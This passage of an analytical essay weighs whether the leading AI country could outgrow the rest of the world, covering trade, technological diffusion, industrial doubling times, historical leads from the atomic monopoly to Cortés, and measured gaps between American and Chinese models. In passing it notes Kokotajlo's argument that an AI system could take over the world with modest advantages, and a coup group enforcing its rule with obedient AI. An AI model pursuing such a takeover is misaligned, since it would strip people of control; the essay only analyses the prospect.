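One of Davidson's four objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so the unit that grows faster with size is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would at first grow three times as fast as the American one. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. It could then stop trading and still grow faster than the rest, which also lets it insist on trade terms that preserve its lead.

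Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72%, or China to two thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain started at 1% and took four centuries. A bloc of countries could also reach a majority by adding members. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one of them left. Their combined share is well under half at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so comes closer to measuring physical output.

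No country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output by two-thirds. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. But the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of that, while the rest of the world kept ASML and Taiwan's chip factories and lost only a third, the country's share would drop to 43%. Davidson thinks a gradual withdrawal by the leader is more likely than a sudden end to trade.

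Davidson takes technological diffusion most seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because AI labor is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are abroad. An American AI system might direct workers in a German plant to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. The United States could lead in AI while most of the new industry grew elsewhere.

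To keep exports from reducing its country's share of future world output, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer. Each company profits from its own exports, while the whole country bears the loss, so competing companies would keep selling unless the state stopped them. But a ban might send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

The last objection is that a group that breaks away could itself split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. Davidson replies that a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away, and that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. The first reply is convincing for one state, but a bloc with barely more than half of world output would have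 to trust every member not to leave or switch sides.

He concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The most likely version is an American-led coalition that extends today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could try the same. A small group that seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AI systems to enforce its limits on trade.

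### How much a lead of months is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast as today, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks and spying would also become much rarer, because in a laboratory where AI systems did all the work, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. He thought even a small nation such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of perhaps six months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

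Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo pointed out that in a rapid explosion, AI six months behind the best would be far weaker. Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. But a software explosion has to end, and the other countries would soon afterward have AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial build-out still had many years to go, they would have time to catch up.

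Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so he thought the leader would already own more than half of the useful industry when its rivals' software caught up. But he withdrew one version of the Israeli example, in which Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He thought the United States would catch up quite fast in that case.

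The disagreement is largely about how fast physical industry can double. The table shows how fast a country's economy would have to grow to match the combined output of the rest of the world during its lead. The figures favor the leader because they leave out growth in other economies.

| Starting share of world output | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead | Doubling time needed with a two-year lead |
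|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (roughly the United States) | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| 20% (roughly China) | 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.9 months | 3.6 months |

In his essay, Davidson guessed that physical capital would double in about a year immediately after AGI. At that pace, a six-month lead would raise the American share only from 25% to 32%. He later added that AI would be more capable by the end of a software explosion, which made faster doubling more plausible than he had thought.

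He also doubted that the leader could keep all the gains, because ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson thought that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers would take many months, which is too long for a leader with a six-month advantage.

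### The industrial explosion and its electricity

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast industry could double. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests its output.

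Binder applied this method to 402 American industries, using 2017 tables and replacing workers with robots and chips. He found that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because an extra factory is useless without staff. Robots would remove that limit by staffing new factories. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Output would still double every 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of it.

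The calculation assumes no new technology, which makes it conservative. But it also assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to this. He expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today.

An industrial explosion needs electricity for smelters, mines, factories and robots as well as for chips. Binder expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly at first, because it is already a large industry and power plants take a lot of capital. It would double in about four years, then again in another two. A country with spare generating capacity, or with companies that can build plants and power lines quickly, would have an advantage in those early years, before robots build the power plants too.

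The choice of fuel also affects the pace. Binder thinks coal and natural gas could power growth for a long time, though cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one. Over six years, output would grow 64-fold if it doubled every year but only eightfold if it doubled every two years. That difference would far outweigh a few months' lead in AI. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, argues in a comment that solar-powered factories may have a longer minimum doubling time than the essay allows, because of the energy they need. If a factory's panels took a year to generate the energy needed to build a second factory and its panels, the factory could not double in less than a year on that power alone, however capable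 its robots were.

A state that builds quickly could therefore overtake the software leader. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance. Suppose two countries start with equal industry. One gets AGI two years earlier, but its industry takes two years to double because permits are slow and power is short. Its rival's industry doubles every year once it has AGI. When the rival gets AGI, the leader's industry is twice as large. Two years later they are equal again, and after that the rival is ahead.

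China, which builds power plants much faster than the United States, is the obvious candidate for the rival. In his essay, Davidson likewise thought China more likely to pass half of world output if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. But the rival also needs AGI, which it could develop, buy or steal. If the leader could keep AGI from the rival indefinitely, fast construction with human workers would not be enough.

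Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that if economies double every year, a state with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. But more production does not necessarily give a state control over others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons.

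### Solar energy beyond Earth

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms to claim the rest, along with the solar system's other resources. Using all of that energy could raise output about a billionfold if there were enough raw materials, and the country that controlled it would far outproduce everyone on Earth.

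Space resources would make a country dominant only if it could take nearly all of them. Davidson asks, but does not settle, whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it got only 60%, its share would be no larger than before. The first country to arrive might have a lasting advantage, but other countries would see what was at stake and try to stop it.

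Even without a winner-takes-all effect, a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. A country that reached 90% of world output through better technology would eventually hit the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it would keep that share even after everyone's technology was equal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races for such resources among the decisions that could come quickly and be hard to reverse, and recommends working out a legal framework for property claims beforehand. Energy from space cannot help a country win the early stages of the contest, because the country first needs an industry large enough to collect it.

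### Forecasts of slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, puts the gain for the United States at 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide, and a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45% for the United States. Even if the United States gained the full 45% and other countries gained nothing, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%.

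These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labor. For AI that could do every task, the Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by at least 45% a year, but the Council excludes AGI from its own analysis. Binder complains that economists mostly avoid the question by denying the premise, and that Acemoglu's figure in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and the low forecasts do not show that growth would stay slow if AI could do everything.

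Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled some intermediate cases in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. At that rate, output would double about every five years, compared with every two years in Davidson's calculation.

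Others accept that AI will be transformative but doubt that better models will determine how quickly the transformation happens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while people and organizations change more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced.

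Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a good reply to doubts about whether an explosion will happen, but a delay could still change which country leads it. If the leader took three years to reorganize its industry around AI, a rival six months behind in software could have equally good models long before the fast growth began. The advantage would then go to the country that reorganized faster, which might not be the one that invented the technology.

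The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrializing countries left the rest behind. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third. Its evidence on AI use points more to a gap between poor countries and everyone else. Middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity.

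The Council of Economic Advisers is part of the White House, so it has an interest in presenting the administration's policies as successful. It describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". In Davidson's model, such exports would make the United States richer but help other countries keep up, so a government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to restrict many of these exports.

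## Historical cases of technological and energy leads

No state has yet held an AI lead of the kind the growth models describe, but states have held large leads in weapons, industry and energy. Both sides of the argument often cite the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### The atomic monopoly

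For most of that time, the United States had very few bombs. The table compares the official count in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
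| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The bombs were also hard to use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) recounts that in April 1947 President Truman learned that all 13 were unassembled and that few people were trained to put them together. In a 1946 test at Bikini Atoll, a bomber in perfect weather missed its target, a battleship painted bright red, by more than 500 yards, and the ship stayed afloat.

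American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives an estimate, made at the time, that the armed forces needed about 400 bombs. On either count, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended. The Americans knew how to make a bomb, but they were short of uranium and plutonium for the cores. Technical problems at the Hanford reactor threatened even the existing supply of plutonium.

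The United States still tried to use its atomic monopoly to win political concessions. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in September 1945 that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov responded with jokes of his own to show the Americans that the threat would gain them nothing.

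In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy and punish violators, and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Soviet negotiators objected that Washington could use its monopoly to force others to accept the plan. The Soviets wanted every country to destroy its bombs first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* adds that Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically in the meantime.

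The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet bomb program. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States moved three squadrons of B-29 bombers to England, but the blockade lasted until the following May, while a Western airlift supplied the city.

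People disagree about whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had been ruthless enough. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant suggested it could have bombed Soviet cities and kept building bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities would only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures support the second view, at least until 1948. The American army had also shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, so it could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union.

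Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, called for a preventive war. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, guesses that the government refused because voters would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defense.

Graylin cites the four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons as evidence that a lead in AI would not last. The bomb also shows that production can lag far behind invention, since the United States lost its monopoly before it had built the arsenal its planners wanted.

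### How long earlier leads lasted

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, with rough figures for how long the slower one took to catch up.

| Technology | First to have it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
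| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, so a lead of several months in AI would be ordinary. None of the six leads gave one superpower control of the other, but nobody expected a satellite or a crewed spacecraft to do so alone.

States that trailed in a technology often had help catching up. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project early in the war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, knew by 1942 of their attempts. Bostrom adds that a successful demonstration shows everyone else that a technology is possible, and fear of falling behind makes them work harder.

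But he doubts that catching up always gets easier as the gap grows. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who loses the leader's shelter from the wind after dropping too far back. A country several generations behind in AI might not understand the leader's discoveries, or might lack the systems needed to use them.

Secrecy can also protect a lead, especially when the idea doesn't require large factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics who didn't know about this work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. An AI company might keep an algorithm secret for a similar length of time, though more rivals would be looking for it.

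A leader may also misjudge when its lead has ended. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how specially equipped weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and how some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. A rival's first superintelligent system would not leave similar physical evidence.

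### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is a clear example of an advanced force overwhelming a large one. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait after a ground war of 100 hours. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the war to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is worth. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi troops died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

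Other explanations of the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War give technology a smaller role. Before the ground attack, the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks in open desert, which offered few places to hide. Many Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology was decisive in the 1991 Gulf War only because the Iraqis fought badly. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and offered little protection, and they often failed to post lookouts. Even American marines in much older tanks advanced with few losses. In Biddle's account, advanced weapons turned Iraqi mistakes into heavy losses, and a more skilled army with Iraq's equipment would have done much better.

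If Biddle is right, a 25-year lead in technology may not produce such a lopsided result against a competent opponent. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally willing to fight for it. The coalition achieved its limited aim, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### Small forces and local allies

Kokotajlo describes three cases in which small forces with modest technological advantages defeated much larger powers. He uses them to argue that an AI system could take over the world without godlike technology, but they are also relevant to what a state could do with a moderate lead.

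Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives the figures as 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. He conquered the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people, just over two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor and ruled through him. Spain did not control the whole region until 1572.

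In 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and according to Kokotajlo, he had done so by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better strategy and diplomacy as well as better weapons, because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had not. The main objection is that disease helped the conquerors win. Another textbook chapter, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of the Aztec capital as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that a huge army still defended the city, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

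His own figures suggest a different qualification, since roughly 99% of Cortés's army in the final assault came from local peoples who wanted to bring down the Aztecs. About 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside at least 80,000 local warriors. A few hundred men had gained control of a large coalition, which then won the war. A state with better AI might likewise exploit divisions among its rivals, through persuasion or by giving one faction good advice. But the Spanish advantage in steel, horses and gunpowder had taken many centuries to develop, and the Aztecs had no time to copy it. Albuquerque, whose opponents had technology closest to his own, captured ports but did not conquer the empires behind them.

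### British industry and coal

Britain industrialized first, and the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. Its share of total world output, the measure Davidson uses, peaked at only about 9% in Angus Maddison's estimates, because most of the world's people still farmed.

Historians disagree about how much of this Britain owed to coal. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that England and the richest part of China were similarly developed until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because it had coal close to its cities and access to land in the Americas. Most of China's coal lay far from its commercial centers. By one estimate he used, replacing the heat from British coal in 1815 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, about 40% of the area of England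 and Wales.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2007. Using coal prices and the rents that mine owners collected, they found that owning the coalfields added very little to English incomes. Miners could have dug much more coal before 1760 if there had been demand for it, and output grew because demand rose.

Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared cities across Europe and found that those near coalfields grew faster from about 1800, once steam technology was available. They attribute at least 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal. Coal can strongly influence where industry grows even if it didn't start that growth. People had burned it mainly for heat for centuries, and it became far more valuable when engines could turn that heat into motion. AI chips similarly make generating capacity more valuable by using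 electricity for computation.

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but, as Kokotajlo notes, spies and entrepreneurs got the designs out. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain. No great power ever gained the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thinks would have been enough to conquer the world. Several advanced states industrialized at around the same time and held each other in check, even as they divided up much of Africa and Asia.

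### Oil in the Second World War

Oil in the Second World War is a clearer example of how an energy lead can help a state in a long war. The United States produced about three fifths of the world's crude oil at the start of the 1940s and supplied most of what the Allies used. Germany had little oil of its own and depended on Romanian wells and on factories that made fuel from coal.

Allied bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, and the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, but it lacked the fuel to fly them all or to train enough pilots. The extra aircraft were therefore of little use, as AI chips would be in a country without the electricity to run them.

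Germany conquered most of Western Europe in a few weeks in 1940 despite an energy shortage, because it could fight on stockpiles. American oil mattered more the longer the war went on, just as power supply would matter more in a slow intelligence explosion than in a fast one.

Cutting off a weaker state's energy can push it into war before the shortage cripples it, as happened with Japan. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, in response to Japanese expansion in Indochina. With reserves for about two years at most, Japan's leaders chose to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor to protect that campaign. The embargo and blockade did eventually cripple Japan. American submarines sank its tankers, and by early 1945 almost no oil was reaching the country.

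### Spreading a technology or inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Such technologies, including electricity and computers, have uses in many industries and keep improving. The usual theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking most of its profits while the lead lasts. Ding thinks that accounts of great powers pay too much attention to who invents things.

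Ding's cases include the decades before the First World War, when Germany led in the new chemical industry but the United States overtook every other country in productivity. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. Ding argues that a major reason it never did is that the United States used computers across more of its economy.

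Electricity spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first large power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half the power in American factories until about 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to get the full benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison's success did little for America's position in the world, and that every developed country now has electricity.

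If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in the best model will matter much less than a country's ability to use good models in factories, offices and armed forces. Abundant electricity would help, because widespread use needs a lot of computing. But Ding's mechanism depends on human engineers, who take years to train. An AI that could do an engineer's work might install and adapt itself in much less time. His cases also concern economic leadership over several decades, so they are weaker evidence against a sudden military advantage.

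### Converting months into years

To compare an AI lead with these cases, multiply its length by how much faster than usual technology is advancing:

equivalent lead = calendar lead × speed-up

If progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. For six months to equal a 25-year lead, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War, progress would have to run at fifty times the ordinary pace.

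| Calendar lead | Equivalent at ten times the ordinary pace | Speed-up needed to equal 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 100 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 25 times |
| 2 years | 20 years | 12.5 times |

The tenfold pace comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which imagines a century of discoveries in a decade. At that pace, a five-month AI lead would be worth about as much as the atomic monopoly. A fiftyfold pace is well beyond what Davidson and Houlden thought possible without a paradigm change.

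Kokotajlo's 2019 essay equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. However, the essay assumes a speed-up of only 10 to 100 times, which would make six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years.

The full speed-up must also last for the whole lead. If the pace rose steadily from the ordinary rate to ten times that rate over the six months, it would average 5.5 times the ordinary rate, and the lead would equal less than three years of ordinary progress.

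The formula's larger error is to treat progress in AI as progress in weapons. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, two for research and eight for testing, building factories and training crews. If AI makes only the research ten times as fast, the weapon takes 8.2 years. Weapons development is then only about 1.2 times as fast as before, so a six-month lead is worth about seven months at the earlier pace.

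The coalition entered the Gulf War with better equipment than Iraq's, and that equipment was already in service, including the Abrams tank (since 1980) and the F-117 stealth aircraft (since 1983). Even so, more than five months passed between the first American deployments to Saudi Arabia and the first air strikes. A delay that long would use up most of a six-month lead in AI.

Software also takes time to reach soldiers. Graylin writes that the US military can need more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. If the leading country took 12 months to approve each model and a rival six months behind took none, the rival's forces would get each new capability six months before the leader's. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies have far shorter delays.

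Some uses would avoid most of this. A program that breaks into enemy networks needs no factory, and a better targeting system can go into drones that already exist. The conversion is therefore most reliable for cyberattack and least reliable for ships, aircraft and missiles, unless robots also make the factories much faster.

### Few cases, and none like AI

The cases are few, and people chose them because something remarkable happened. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his examples prove nothing about AI. He found Albuquerque by looking for a third conqueror to go with Cortés and Pizarro, and searching for successes is a poor way to learn how often such attempts fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with the same kinds of weapons, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have survived.

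Sceptics' examples have a similar bias. Bostrom's six races were all between superpowers that could afford to catch up, so one would expect short lags. A weaker country might have taken decades to catch up, or never caught up at all.

The cases also cannot show whether an AI lead would widen by itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence may differ from past general-purpose technologies in ways that would let a leader turn an early lead into lasting economic dominance. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one. Steam engines contributed a little more to their own development, since they pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people still had to invent every improvement.

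## Measured gaps between American and Chinese models

The lags in Bostrom's six superpower races ran from one month to five years. American AI models have led Chinese ones by roughly half a year for much of the time since 2023, though estimates range from a couple of weeks to 14 months.

### Counting a lead in months

The American lead on a given day can be measured as the number of months since the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it this way using its Capabilities Index and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In data that run to about the end of 2025, the lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

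At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. It had not passed OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and had 146.8, so the lag on 31 December was eight and a half months. The lag would grow by a day each day until a Chinese model passed o3, and then drop suddenly. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore be shorter than one made just before it, even if the longer trend has not changed.

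The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, 140 to 153, includes the scores of both o3 and the much newer GPT-5.2, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the gap doesn't mean much.

### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.

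The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested V4 and several American models on nine benchmarks in five fields, then fitted a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability together. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, V4 appeared to match models only two months old.

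The results for V4 and GPT-5.5, an American model from the same month, suggest why.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
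| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

V4 is close to American models on well-known public tests but far behind on the two tests that developers could not have practiced on. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had the results, so it did not select them to make V4 look bad. By CAISI's overall scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

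Other readers of DeepSeek's report also thought the lag was at the long end. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* found V4 consistent with an American lead of about seven months that may be widening, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* described the gap as wider than three to six months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points. At the end of 2025, the best American model had led the best Chinese one by about eight months and nine points. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the capability gap had hardly changed, but the lead in months had halved because the frontier was moving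 about twice as fast.

The lag seemed to shrink further in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages) on the testing site Arena. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cut his estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute under the title "China has caught up in frontier AI".

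That claim was too strong, since K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* reports that K3's preliminary index score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 10 to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

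Two months later, the top ten models in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all American. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported this on 8 December in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10. Has the US-China AI gap widened again?", 2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In January the difference had been four points.

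Part of that change comes from a new version of the ranking, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. But Huxiu attributes the last six points to new models, which raised the top American score by seven points and the top Chinese score by one in little more than a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

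| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier | April 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 and American models | April 2026 | 8 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier | July 2026 | 3 to 5 |
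| Ahmed | Chinese models and competitors | November 2026 | Up to 9 |

Chinese models' lag behind American ones is clearly shorter than it was in early 2024. Since then it has moved between about three and nine months, with no trend that holds across methods of measurement. Because models now improve faster, a seven-month lag is a larger capability gap than it was in 2024, and the capability gap probably widened in late 2026.

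### Why the measures disagree

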